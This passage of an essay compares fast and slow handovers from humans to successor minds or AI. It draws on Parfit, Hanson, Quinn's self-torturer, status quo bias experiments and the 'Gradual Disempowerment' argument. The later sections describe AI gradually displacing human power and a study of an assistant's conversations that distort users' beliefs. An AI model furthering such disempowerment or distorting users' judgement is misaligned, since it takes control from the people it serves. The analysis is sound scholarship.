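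Weber illustrates this with an object made of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to settle in. If $r$ parts change in each unit of time, then once the process is under way the share of settled parts is

$$L = 1 - \frac{3r}{100}$$

for any $r$ up to 33. Replacing one part at a time keeps this share at 97 per cent, while replacing five gives 85 per cent and ten gives 70. At 34, the last original part goes before the first replacement has settled, and the share falls to zero. So speed matters only in relation to the settling time. If new parts settled in twice as fast, the surgeons could work twice as fast without any loss.

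This reply also explains how two identical finished brains could belong to different people. A perfect duplicate of you that had no causal connection to you would not be you, so identity must depend on history as well as on the finished brain. Weber accepts that some intermediate speeds may leave it unsettled whether a person survives. Such vagueness is much harder to accept about oneself than about trees and cars, where Weber points out that people already tolerate it.

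The account depends on the assumption that a person survives only if the same brain continues to exist. Parfit imagines two surgeons who replace a person's brain with replicas of its parts. One does it in a hundred operations, each time removing a hundredth of the brain and inserting a replica of that part. The other removes all the parts before inserting all the replicas. Parfit asks whether the difference between life and death could depend on whether the new parts spend some time joined to the old ones. He thinks being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival, so in his view the slower method has no important advantage.

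Weber's arithmetic can also be applied loosely to a society, where it helps illustrate Hendrycks's idea that new minds should join at a rate the community can assimilate. Suppose successors take over a tenth of all posts each year in the Short Case, and need three years to learn a job and the customs around it. After the first few years, successors who are still learning hold about 30 per cent of posts, compared with 1 per cent in the Long Case. If learning takes ten years, they hold every post by the end of the Short Case. The Short Case would be much less disruptive if successors learned quickly.

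### Hanson on drifting into strangeness

A slow transition can change people just as much as a fast one. The economist Robin Hanson thinks people fear AI mainly because of the size of the change. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear Of Future* (2023), he assumes that humans are culturally very flexible, that cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If so, our descendants will soon have values very different from ours, even if nobody builds AI.

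In one thought experiment, successors' values end up equally far from ours in both versions, but get there sooner in one. Hanson judges both versions the same way. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he says we should accept changes in digital minds' values roughly like those humans would have gone through without them, even if digital minds "more quickly reach any given cultural distance". He doesn't think all such drift is good, and blames it for falling fertility, among other things.

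Hanson also argues in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) that AIs are literally our descendants, because most of what humans pass on is now culture, and people are giving AIs tendencies such as laughter, friendship and law. He compares opposing AIs to banning space travel because people in space might one day dominate those on Earth. By his definition of descent, llamas that had learned everything they knew from chimps would count as the chimps' descendants. Panickssery uses the word in a narrower sense, so the two can agree about speed and still disagree about replacement.

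The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, replies that Hanson's premises could support the opposite conclusion. If ordinary human drift really leads to a future that we would find worthless even after careful thought, people who care about the future have a reason to steer human values too, and no reason to relax about AI. We are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix our values, but this proves little, because almost anyone is glad to have the values they have. Carlsmith asks whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection. Aristotle might be, if someone could explain to him why slavery is wrong. But Hanson cannot give this comforting answer, because he thinks reasoning explains little of how values change. Carlsmith is also uneasy about controlling what future people value, and does not claim to have resolved the matter.

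Speed still matters because it affects who is alive to experience the change. If cultural change sped up fiftyfold, a thousand years of it at today's rate would fit into twenty. Aristotle never lived under our laws, but someone who was thirty at the start of those twenty years would be fifty at the end, surrounded by more powerful people or machines with alien values. Hanson warns that fast change could bring this overlap, and with it conflict. His *AI is Acceleration* adds that descendants have usually won their conflicts with living ancestors. One of his readers points out that a sudden AI takeover differs from ordinary drift in that all humans die. That difference doesn't depend on speed, because values can drift any distance without anyone dying early, and a takeover that killed everyone would be just as bad for its victims if it took a century to prepare.

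### The boiling-frog worry as a problem of reasoning

Supporters of slow change often count it as an advantage that each step is easy to accept. The boiling-frog worry is that this ease is dangerous. Part of the worry is psychological, since people may not notice small changes. But a problem of reasoning remains even if they notice every change. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn 1990) gives the classic example.

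A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has settings from 0 to 1,000, and the current rises so little between neighbouring settings that he cannot feel the difference. Each week he may try out all the settings before returning to his current one. He can then stay there or move up by one, in which case he receives $10,000. He can never permanently go back down. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains, his preferences form a loop:

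$$0 \prec 1 \prec 2 \prec \cdots \prec 1000 \prec 0$$

where $a \prec b$ means that he prefers $b$ to $a$. He always prefers the next setting, because it feels the same and pays more. Yet after 1,000 weeks, or about nineteen years, he has ten million dollars and is in such pain that he would gladly give up the money to return to 0.

Applied to a transition, the reasoning has this form:

1. Each step seems at least as good as stopping where we are.
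2. The final state is much worse than the state we started from.
3. So accepting every step is not a good reason to accept the final state.

The argument offers no evidence for its second premise. Someone who learns a language one word at a time also changes a lot in tiny steps, and is better off for it. Critics of a slow replacement must therefore show separately that its endpoint is bad. But the argument does undermine the defence that nobody objected along the way. This is a problem for Panickssery's condition that each generation endorse the next, because the first generation might not endorse the last even if every generation endorsed its successor.

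It also limits what we can conclude from a prediction Chalmers makes about uploading. He expects that once people have friends with partly artificial brains who behave normally, the belief that the procedure kills people will come to seem "faintly ridiculous". That is probably true, but the friends would behave normally even if the procedure did kill people, so their behaviour doesn't settle whether anyone survives it.

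The first premise can also be challenged. If the final setting is agony and the first is painless, perhaps some steps do make the man worse off in ways he can't detect by comparing neighbouring settings. The money also means less to him as he gets richer, so at some point another $10,000 may not be worth even a tiny increase in pain. On this view, he has misjudged some of the steps. Portmore, in *What’s a rational self-torturer to do?*, grants for the sake of argument that each advance satisfies the man's preferences better than staying put, but argues that at certain settings the man could advance only by responding inappropriately to his reasons, which nobody ought to do. Quinn's solution is for the man to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it.

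The man's reasoning doesn't depend on waiting a week between steps. If he turned the dial once a minute, he would reach the top in under seventeen hours. Yet he would refuse ten million dollars to jump straight from 0 to 1,000. The danger comes from the small steps and the rule against going back, and a fast transition can have both. Slowness might even help him, by giving him more time to try the distant settings and think about where to stop.

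Human generations are in a worse position than the self-torturer in one respect, because he can compare setting 0 with setting 1,000 every week, while nobody lives through both ends of the Long Case. Later generations may also want different things from earlier ones, so a sequence of choices that looks inconsistent may not be a mistake by any single person.

### Continuity, descent and the chance to refuse

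People who favour slowness might instead ask for descent by birth or for continuity. Descent gives no reason to prefer the Long Case, because its successors are no more our biological children than those in the Short Case. Continuity gives a better reason, provided that successors need many years to settle into the institutions they inherit.

It is less clear which case gives people a better chance to refuse. An adult in the Short Case can remember the world before the handover and compare it with the world ten years later, but has very little time to organise resistance. A woman born in the hundredth year of the Long Case has her whole life to object to the next step, but knows the original world only from records and older people's accounts. How often people can refuse depends on institutions as much as on duration. A ten-year transition with a binding vote every year gives them ten chances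 to stop, while a three-hundred-year transition with a vote every century gives them three. If the earlier steps are irreversible, a vote to stop can prevent only the steps that remain.

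## Experiments on status quo bias and the reversal test

A slow replacement preserves the familiar world for longer, so people may prefer it only because they are used to that world. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspect a similar mistake in debates about raising human intelligence through genetic engineering. They review experiments on status quo bias and propose two tests for detecting it in moral judgments.

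### Mugs, investments and electricity

In one experiment, students filled in a short questionnaire and received either a decorated mug or a large bar of Swiss chocolate. They could then swap by holding up a card marked "Trade". The gifts were assigned at random, so about half the students should have received the one they liked less, yet about 90 per cent kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord admit that keeping the gift may not be a mistake. The students may have quickly grown fond of their gifts, and it is not irrational to keep something you are fond of.

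Fondness is less likely to explain choices about investments. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, asked people to imagine inheriting money from a great-uncle and choosing between a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Some participants read that much of the money was already in one of these, and that the taxes and fees for moving it were insignificant. Participants were much more likely to choose an investment when it was the existing one.

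Another study asked California electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had much more reliable electricity than the other.

| Current service | Preferred their own service | Preferred the other group's service |
|---|---|---|
| More reliable | 60.2% | 5.7% |
| Less reliable | 58.3% | 5.8% |

The households in these figures were not randomly assigned to their service. A family used to power cuts may already own a gas stove and a good torch, and would then gain less from paying for a better supply.

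Later research mostly supports the bias but finds that its strength varies. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's scenarios in preregistered experiments with two groups of just over 300 Americans. The bias appeared in three of the four. It was strongest when people divided a budget between safer cars and safer roads. The odds of choosing a particular division were at least about two and a half times as high when it was the existing one as when another division was. The bias was weaker for job offers and weaker still for investments. It hardly appeared when people chose the colour of a car they had ordered.

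Xiao and colleagues suggest that the exception arose because a buyer can change the colour just by telling the dealer, and knows exactly what they will get. Someone who changes jobs may have to move house and work with people they might not like. Participants may have considered such drawbacks even though the scenario didn't mention them. If so, the experiments partly measure sensible caution.

Results from the exchange experiment have also been mixed. Some economists made the effect disappear by changing the procedure, so Fehr and Kübler (2022), in *The Endowment Effect in the General Population*, followed the procedure that critics recommended. As part of a national survey, interviewers gave German households either a towel or a notebook with a pen, each worth about five euros, and later offered a swap. Only 32 per cent swapped, well below the half expected by chance but well above the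 tenth or so who traded in the mug experiment. People who swapped were more likely to move house within Germany the following year, so the choice seems related to how people handle larger changes. It had no connection with how strongly people disliked losses in hypothetical gambles, although dislike of losses is the usual explanation for the effect. Culture may matter too. Young children and some other primates also refuse to exchange, but *How the Custom Suppresses the Endowment Effect* describes an exception among the Kanak people of New Caledonia.

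So we have reason to suspect that some of the preference for a slow transition is bias, but we can't infer how much from people's tendency to keep towels.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord's first test works like this:

1. Take something that can go up or down, such as average intelligence, and find someone who thinks that raising it would make things worse overall.
2. Ask whether lowering it would also make things worse.
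3. If they say yes, ask why the present level should be better than the levels on either side.
4. If they have no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

If $W(x)$ is how well things go at level $x$, and $x_0$ is the present level, the person believes that for some small change $\epsilon$

$$W(x_0) > W(x_0 + \epsilon) \quad \text{and} \quad W(x_0) > W(x_0 - \epsilon)$$

This makes the present level a local optimum, like the top of a hill. Few levels are local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the world were at one. The person therefore has to explain the coincidence, though the test doesn't prove them wrong.

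People who oppose both increasing and decreasing a trait can sometimes justify keeping it as it is. For example, evolution has probably set the size of the human heart close to the best size for the body. Bostrom and Ord doubt that the same is true of intelligence, since people now live very differently from their ancestors and evolution favours having descendants over living well.

Another possible answer is the *transition cost*, the one-off cost of moving between two states, whatever the value of either. Few people doubt that the metric system is better than American customary units, but the United States might still be right not to switch because of the expense. Someone can therefore oppose change in both directions without thinking the present level is best. Bostrom and Ord reply that people easily exaggerate these costs. Schools would have to rewrite their curricula for more intelligent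 children, but they often rewrite them anyway, and the benefits would be permanent while the cost would not. They accept that transition costs can outweigh a small benefit. For example, making everyone four inches taller would mean altering clothes, vehicles and buildings for no obvious gain.

Opponents of enhancement can also appeal to risk. Bostrom and Ord answer that unknown consequences may be good as well as bad. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or modern medicine. The philosopher Steve Clarke is less sure that the tribe would gain. It would probably live longer, but people in simple pre-industrial societies seem to be at least as happy as people in industrial ones. In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*,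 Clarke (2016) also argues that opponents of enhancement can meet the burden of proof in a way that Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the reversal test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the reversal test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely to contain a local optimum than a narrow one. For example, thinking that people should be neither one foot tall nor twenty isn't a sign of status quo bias.

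### The poisoned water supply

The double reversal test is also meant to deal with transition costs and risk. Suppose a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to offset the damage. Most people would agree to use the therapy.

Years later, the poison is about to disappear. If nobody does anything, people will become more intelligent than they were before it arrived. Putting more poison in the water to prevent this seems absurd. Bostrom and Ord argue that if it's good to let intelligence rise in this case, there is a strong case for using the therapy even if there had never been any poison.

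The story separates two meanings of "status quo". One is the present level of intelligence, which the therapy protects. The other is whatever happens if nobody intervenes, which is a rise in intelligence once the poison is gone. Someone who supports the therapy but later refuses to poison the water has first protected the present level and then allowed intelligence to rise above it, so they can't think that level has any special importance.

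A critic might say that people would have had years to get used to the therapy before its full effects appeared. Bostrom and Ord think this would make little difference to anyone's discomfort. But time to adjust is one of the main points in dispute in the debate about speed, so a story that allows for it already includes some of what defenders of slowness want.

Bostrom and Ord also imagine the disaster recurring, with a new therapy each time, until people are far more intelligent than they are now. They ask at which point anyone should have refused the therapy or kept the poison. Quinn's self-torturer faces much the same challenge, since he can't say which turn of the dial he should have refused. The repeated story therefore supports a large change only if each step is an improvement and the steps' combined effect isn't something worse.

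### Leaving the experience machine

Researchers have tried a kind of reversal on Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, an imaginary device that gives people any experiences they like while their bodies float in a tank. Most people say they wouldn't plug in, and many philosophers conclude that people care about living in the real world, not only about how life feels.

Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, asked students to imagine that they had always been in an experience machine, which simulates a life, and could now leave. When told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay. When told nothing about their real life, 46 per cent chose to stay. When told that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half chose to stay. If contact with reality mattered most to people, we would expect many more to have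 chosen the real life in Monaco.

Dan Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the status quo from the thought experiment. Participants chose for a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine and half outside it, and their answers split almost evenly. In Nozick's original version, 84 per cent of Weijers's participants had rejected the machine.

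So someone who recoils from life as an upload may partly be objecting to losing the life they know. But De Brigard's students may have had a good reason for staying, because leaving the machine would have meant losing everyone they loved, or thought they loved.

### Applying the test to speed

Bostrom and Ord don't apply their test to speed, but the pace of a transition can go up or down just as intelligence can. Suppose a transition is on course to last 100 years, and someone rejects a plan to finish it in 90. To apply the test, we would ask whether they would prefer it to take 110.

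If they say yes, they pass the test, because they aren't defending the present pace. Bostrom and Ord make a similar point about Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement because it gives parents too much control over their children, but seems to think parents already have too much. Still, a person can pass the test on speed and be biased toward the world as it is now. Such a person would welcome every extension of the transition, since they would most like it never to happen. We could check for this bias by asking whether they would also like to reverse some of the changes that have already taken place.

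The US President's Council on Bioethics came close to asking this question in its report *Beyond Therapy*. It worried that much longer lives might lose some of their worth, and wondered whether people already lived too long. It then said that it would not favour shorter lives, but did not claim that the present length was ideal. Bostrom and Ord say that if the council thinks both longer and shorter lives would be worse, it should explain why.

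A person who rejects both 90 years and 110 years needs to give a similar reason. They might say that courts and schools can't adapt any faster, which evidence on the measured costs of rapid change could support, and that a longer transition would leave diseases uncured for longer. Because a faster transition risks one harm and a slower one risks the other, the best pace may well lie somewhere in between. But the person still has to explain why it should be close to the present pace. Rejecting both ten years and ten thousand years needs much less explanation, because of the limit on very large changes.

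Today's pace of change is an especially poor default. For most of history, people died in a world much like the one they were born into. But in the United States, life expectancy rose by about thirty years in a single century. Evolution can't have fitted people to a pace that hardly any of their ancestors experienced. And if change is already speeding up, "carrying on as we are" could mean either keeping the present speed, which would require acting to stop the acceleration, or leaving things alone, which would let change keep accelerating.

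The double reversal test is less effective here. Suppose an epidemic among engineers would stretch the hundred-year transition to 120 years, but new tools bring it back to a hundred. When the engineers recover, the tools will shorten it to eighty unless people put them away. Someone who would keep using the tools has a reason to welcome them even without an epidemic. But someone who thinks institutions need the full century could put them away without seeming foolish, because doing so harms nobody directly, whereas poisoning the water damages people's brains.

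Bostrom and Ord's reply about transition costs is also weaker against slowness than against refusing to change at all. If two transitions lead to the same endpoint, the permanent benefits come either way, and speed affects only how soon they start. Let $b$ be the yearly improvement at the endpoint compared with now. If the improvement builds up evenly and both histories end on the same date, a transition of $T$ years misses out on $bT/2$ along the way. On this count, the faster transition is better only if its extra transition costs are below

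$$\frac{b\,(T_{\text{slow}} - T_{\text{fast}})}{2}$$

For transitions of ten and three hundred years, this comes to 145 years of the full improvement. That could justify a great deal of disruption if the improvement is large, but it doesn't grow with the length of the future. In the Short Case and the Long Case, $b$ is zero, so any extra disruption counts against the Short Case.

Enthusiasts for speed should face the same questions. Someone who opposes every delay because delay leads to deaths should be asked whether they would support going faster than now, perhaps by moving doctors and teachers into AI research. If they wouldn't, they too are treating the present pace as about right and need to say why. If they would, they pass the reversal test, but they should say where they would stop and why. Bostrom and Ord note that opponents of enhancement could accuse its supporters of a bias in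 favour of the new. Wanting to go faster regardless of the present pace may be a sign of that bias.

Copying the investment experiment would be a more direct check. Researchers could ask some people to choose between transitions of ten, fifty, a hundred and three hundred years, and give others the same choice but tell them that one of these was already the plan. If each duration became more popular when it was the plan, status quo bias would be affecting people's views about speed. Surveys of the pace people prefer can't show this unless they also vary what respondents believe the current pace is.

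### Objections to the test

Birch (2008), in *Neoliberalising Bioethics*, objects that the reversal test puts different kinds of harm on a single scale. Enhancement might threaten equality, while deliberately damaging people's intelligence would threaten justice. This is a fair warning about words like "intelligence", but the test doesn't require the two harms to be alike. Someone can answer it by pointing out that different things go wrong in each direction, though they must still show that, starting from the present level, the harms outweigh the benefits.

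Birch also objects that Bostrom and Ord treat the present as a fixed point when societies are always changing. Asking about speed avoids this problem because it assumes change is already happening. Birch also makes the good point that people may prize intelligence only because today's society rewards it, in which case supporters of enhancement have a status quo bias of their own. The same could be true of people who want a faster transition because they value productivity.

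Birch also objects that losses really hurt more than equal gains please, citing the economist Richard Layard's claim that they affect happiness twice as much. Bostrom and Ord can accept this, since they count people's emotional reactions among the consequences of a change. They warn only that people may misjudge how strong those reactions will be. Someone who loses a profession they love, for example, may suffer badly but recover sooner than they expected.

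Wikipedia's article on the *Reversal test* describes an objection by Alfred Nordmann, who says that human beings are not sets of separate parameters that can be improved one at a time, without regard to their history. This matters for speed because a different pace also changes which generations bear the burdens and what people remember of the old world. Nordmann also compares Bostrom and Ord to creationists, who take advantage of biologists' inability to prove evolution beyond all doubt. Clarke thinks the comparison is unfair, since creationists ignore overwhelming evidence and there is no comparable evidence against enhancement. Christian Weidemann thinks the double reversal test may obscure the practical question, which is often just whether the benefits are worth the transition costs.

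In *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, Janhonen suggests that status quo bias probably has some lasting adaptive value. That may be a reason to give it some weight, but an instinct that helped people in a slowly changing world may be a poor guide to how fast today's world should change.

### Cohen's defence of existing things

G. A. Cohen's principle about keeping valuable things, which Masny's account of history relies on, offers another answer to the reversal test. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel 2015) uses the principle to argue that status quo bias is sometimes rational. Nebel uses "bias" to mean only a tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, whether or not that tendency is a mistake.

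The biblical story of Job illustrates the principle. Job's children die, and God later gives him ten more. Even if the new children are wonderful, Job has reason to wish that the first had lived. Similarly, someone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence might say that either would damage an existing way of life. Nebel considers this only a partial defense, because the reason to keep that way of life may be weaker than the reasons to change it.

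Cohen thought that Bostrom and Ord's test, which is about how good the consequences of a change would be, did not apply to his principle. Nebel disagrees, arguing that a world in which people preserve what they have reason to preserve is better in that respect, so the principle also affects the value of consequences.

Others think the principle is merely a direct expression of status quo bias in the form of a theory, a charge made in the blog post *Against Conservatism About Value*. This dispute is hard to settle by experiment because the usual sign of bias is that people prefer A when they have A and B when they have B, and Cohen's principle predicts the same pattern whenever A and B are both worth keeping. Choices in which nothing precious is at stake are more informative. The people who favoured an existing research budget weren't protecting anything like Job's children, so some of the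 preference for the status quo must have another source, which could also influence people's views about things that are precious.

Philosophers who accept the principle disagree about its basis. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes three versions and defends one he calls object-affecting conservatism. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) bases reasons to conserve on certain properties of the things themselves, and says this approach bypasses status quo bias instead of trying to make it respectable.

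None of this makes the present pace itself worth keeping. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost. Many people would see no reason to prefer the left just because Britain drives on it now. A rate of change is more like a traffic rule than like a child or a cathedral. Cohen's principle can still favour a slower transition, as it does on Masny's account, but only if the extra time helps preserve something valuable.

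## Evidence that slow change goes unnoticed

Status quo bias makes people want to keep what they have, which ought to slow a transition down. But once a step has become normal, the same bias makes people want to keep it, and anyone who wants to go back has to argue for a change. The boiling-frog worry therefore depends partly on how quickly people come to see a change as normal.

In the 1870s two researchers reported that frogs would stay in water until it killed them if it warmed slowly enough. An earlier experimenter had found that only frogs without brains did this, and modern biologists say that a healthy frog leaves the water if it can.

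### Weather, fish and frozen lakes

The best evidence about people comes from what they post about the weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) used 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, from March 2014 to November 2016. They counted the posts about weather in each county each week, and compared places and seasons that had warmed or cooled by different amounts since the 1980s. An unusually cold week in a cold season prompts extra posts, but these disappear where people have had the same unusual cold for more than five years in a row. People seem to stop remarking on humid heat even sooner, although that estimate is less precise.

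People therefore seem to judge the weather against what they remember from two to eight years ago. If $T_t$ is the temperature in year $t$, the baseline is

$$B_t=\sum_{k=2}^{8} w_k\,T_{t-k}$$

where the weights $w_k$ add up to 1, and the years from two to four years ago count most. Suppose a place warms steadily by 0.05 °C a year and the remembered years are four years old on average (a round figure). People then compare each year with a baseline 0.2 °C cooler. After eighty years the place is 4 °C hotter, and the gap is still 0.2 °C. What stands out is the pace of the change and not its total size.

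People might have stopped remarking on the weather because they had adapted and it no longer bothered them. To check, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that didn't mention weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative even after five to ten years of exposure, so the weather was still making people unhappy.

The number of posts measures what people find worth saying, and someone can stop mentioning the heat while still believing that the climate is changing. Moore and colleagues did find that belief in climate change across counties was related to departures from the recent baseline, even after allowing for longer-term warming, but they call this an initial result. They also expect people to have more trouble getting used to storms and floods than to average temperatures.

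People can lose track of slow change between generations as well as within their own lifetimes. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly used the term *shifting baselines* for his colleagues' habit of treating the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, so that each generation measured decline from a lower point. Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested the idea in 2005 by interviewing three generations of fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest named five times as many depleted species as the youngest, and four times as many depleted fishing sites. But interviews alone can't show whether the young fishers didn't know about past conditions or the old fishers remembered the past as better than it was. Sarah Papworth and colleagues therefore argued in 2009 that a proper test needs independent data on the animals, and that researchers should distinguish people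 who have forgotten the earlier conditions from people who never knew them.

The way a change is displayed also affects how large it seems. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed some participants a graph of a fictional town's slowly rising winter temperatures and showed others only whether the town's lake had frozen each year. The trends matched, but the researchers explain in *Informing the Boiling Frog* that people who saw the lake chart thought climate change had affected the town more. They even thought the temperature had risen more, though their chart didn't show temperature. The result held with records from real lakes, and the researchers tested 799 people in all. A yes-or-no display can therefore make people less indifferent to a change, but it might also make them overestimate it.

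### From weather to power

Suppose people judged the successors' share of public offices as they judge the weather, with the same four-year average memory. A steady handover would add 10 percentage points a year in the Short Case, so by the eighth year the successors' share would be 40 points above the baseline. In the Long Case the gap would be 1.3 points. The Long Case would also last longer than anyone's memory, so Pauly's problem would arise as well as Moore's.

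Nobody has tested whether memory works like this for political change, and there are reasons to expect a difference. Weather varies so much from year to year that a trend is easy to miss, whereas a machine taking over a court is a public event with a date. The judges who lose their jobs also have a motive to remind everyone else of the change, and warming has no equivalent group.

However, changes to human nature could be harder to detect than warming. The gloomy posts suggest that hot weather leaves people's dislike of heat intact, whereas a drug or genetic change that made people more compliant would alter the judgement they needed to assess it. The weather and fishing studies make it plausible that a steady change soon stops attracting attention, but they don't show whether people would give up their institutions or their nature without resisting.

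### Learning to want less

People can also notice a change and stop minding it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He called preferences *adaptive* when people's wants shrink to fit their options without their realising it. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, which he did not object to.

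The economist Amartya Sen cites a health survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, a severely deprived group. Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and expressed no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to see it differently. Both conclude that people's satisfaction is a poor guide to how well their lives are going.

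This idea is easy to abuse, since it lets an outsider dismiss any contentment they disapprove of. The philosopher Serene Khader points out that people who accept bad terms may be making the best bargain available while still wanting something better. Elster suggested a partial test: if someone is free to choose otherwise and still wants what they have, necessity can't have shaped that preference. By the end of the Long Case, nobody could apply this test to courts, because courts run by humans would no longer be available.

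Supporters of a slow transition are counting on the same kind of adaptation. The woman born in the hundredth year of the Long Case doesn't grieve for a world she never knew, and sparing her that grief is one of the main attractions of taking three centuries. But her ease with the world she was born into also gives her little reason to resist the next step. Supporters can count her contentment as suffering avoided, but not as informed approval, and it is only weak evidence that the earlier steps were good. Critics, however, shouldn't dismiss all contentment as a product of adaptation, because then nothing could show that people had accepted a change for good reasons.

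The weather study suggests an even worse possibility, in which people stop noticing a change and get no relief in exchange.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply the worry to AI in detail. Duvenaud, who compared the process to monarchs becoming figureheads, is a co-author. They think institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because economies, states and cultures have always needed people in order to function, and AI could remove that need.

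Firms that replace staff with cheaper and faster AI outcompete firms that don't. Wages currently make up about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. As wages disappear, most people lose their spending power, and businesses have less reason to produce what people want.

States depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments that rely on oil revenue tend to be less accountable to their people, and a government that relies on taxes from AI companies could become less accountable too. It would also have automated police, which, unlike human officers, can't refuse an order.

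An ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them, which gave culture a crude safeguard against harmful ideas. If AI systems can create and spread ideas by themselves, a harmful ideology can survive without healthy human believers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one system to correct another moves the burden onto the first. For example, if the state supported people who lost their wages, they would depend on the state for their income just when it no longer depended on them.

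This scenario doesn't require an AI to seek power or a person to intend the result. Life might seem to improve for a long time, with rapid growth, less crime and better services. Kulveit and colleagues call this stage *relative disempowerment*, in which people may be richer than before but decide less and less. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can no longer secure even basic necessities, and the process could end in extinction.

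The argument also works if everyone can see what is happening. A company director may understand exactly where automation leads and still automate, because a competitor will if they don't. So evidence that people are good at noticing slow change would weaken the argument only a little.

### Objections and newer evidence

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether all humans would lose power. Even if nobody earned wages, some people would still own companies and land, AI could invest for them, and governments could tax whatever AIs earned. If the AIs were aligned, meaning that they did what people intended, the heads of the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them. These leaders would also be few enough to make a deal. Davidson guesses that, if alignment is solved, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme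 concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Kulveit and colleagues' point about shifted burdens is a partial reply, since taxes and property are only as secure as the state that enforces them. For the great majority of people, who own little and have no role in government, it may not matter much whether power has gone to machines or to a few dozen people.

Davidson also thinks that slowness helps. A sudden takeover might be over before anyone could respond, but people could see a gradual problem as it develops and tackle it with better knowledge and tools. This contradicts the boiling-frog worry. Which view is right depends on whether people's understanding grows faster than their power to act shrinks. The extra time won't help them if they learn what has gone wrong only after they have lost their leverage over companies and governments.

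English kings lost power through open conflict, so the comparison with monarchs supports the argument less than it first seems to. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II fled the country. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the broader criticism that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds the loss of control but almost none that slows it, as though people would simply watch. Jedlička points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811–12, and to the rural workers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Writers and other creative workers have already gone on strike over AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union perhaps better placed to cushion job losses, and thinks fear of advanced AI could cause a social rupture before the technology arrives.

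These examples are evidence against the idea that people don't notice. They give less reason for optimism about the outcome, since Jedlička concedes that the early machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues provided some evidence about individuals in *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026). They used AI models to search 1.5 million conversations that people had with the assistant Claude during one week of December 2025 for those that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or in which the user handed over decisions that ought to reflect those values. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe problem, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, such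 cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and users gave them a thumbs-up more often than average.

So people sometimes approve of exchanges that may weaken their judgement, as the boiling-frog worry would predict. But Sharma and colleagues studied single conversations and did not follow anyone long enough to see them become more dependent. The rise over time may also reflect a change in who submits ratings. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study provides little evidence about whether economies or states are becoming less responsive to people.

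### Baselines, thresholds and reviews

If the trouble is that people compare the present with the recent past, one remedy is to make them compare it with a fixed date. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) does this mathematically for a person who relies on an AI adviser:

$$Dis_t = V_{u_0}^{alone}(x_0) - \mathbb{E}[V_t^{beh}]$$

The first term is how well the person could originally have achieved their goals without an adviser. The second is how well they can be expected to achieve those goals at time $t$, given how they now behave. Both terms use the original goals, $u_0$, so a person can't improve their score just by wanting less.

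Measuring change against a fixed baseline can make a sincere change of mind look like a loss. If Aristotle had come to see that slavery was wrong, he would have done worse, judged by his original goals. A fixed baseline also includes whatever was wrong in its starting year. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises a similar problem for Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument relies on institutions serving people well enough today for corrective feedback to work. A society could avoid some of these problems by recording who made which decisions in the first year, without assuming that the values of that year were correct. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation.

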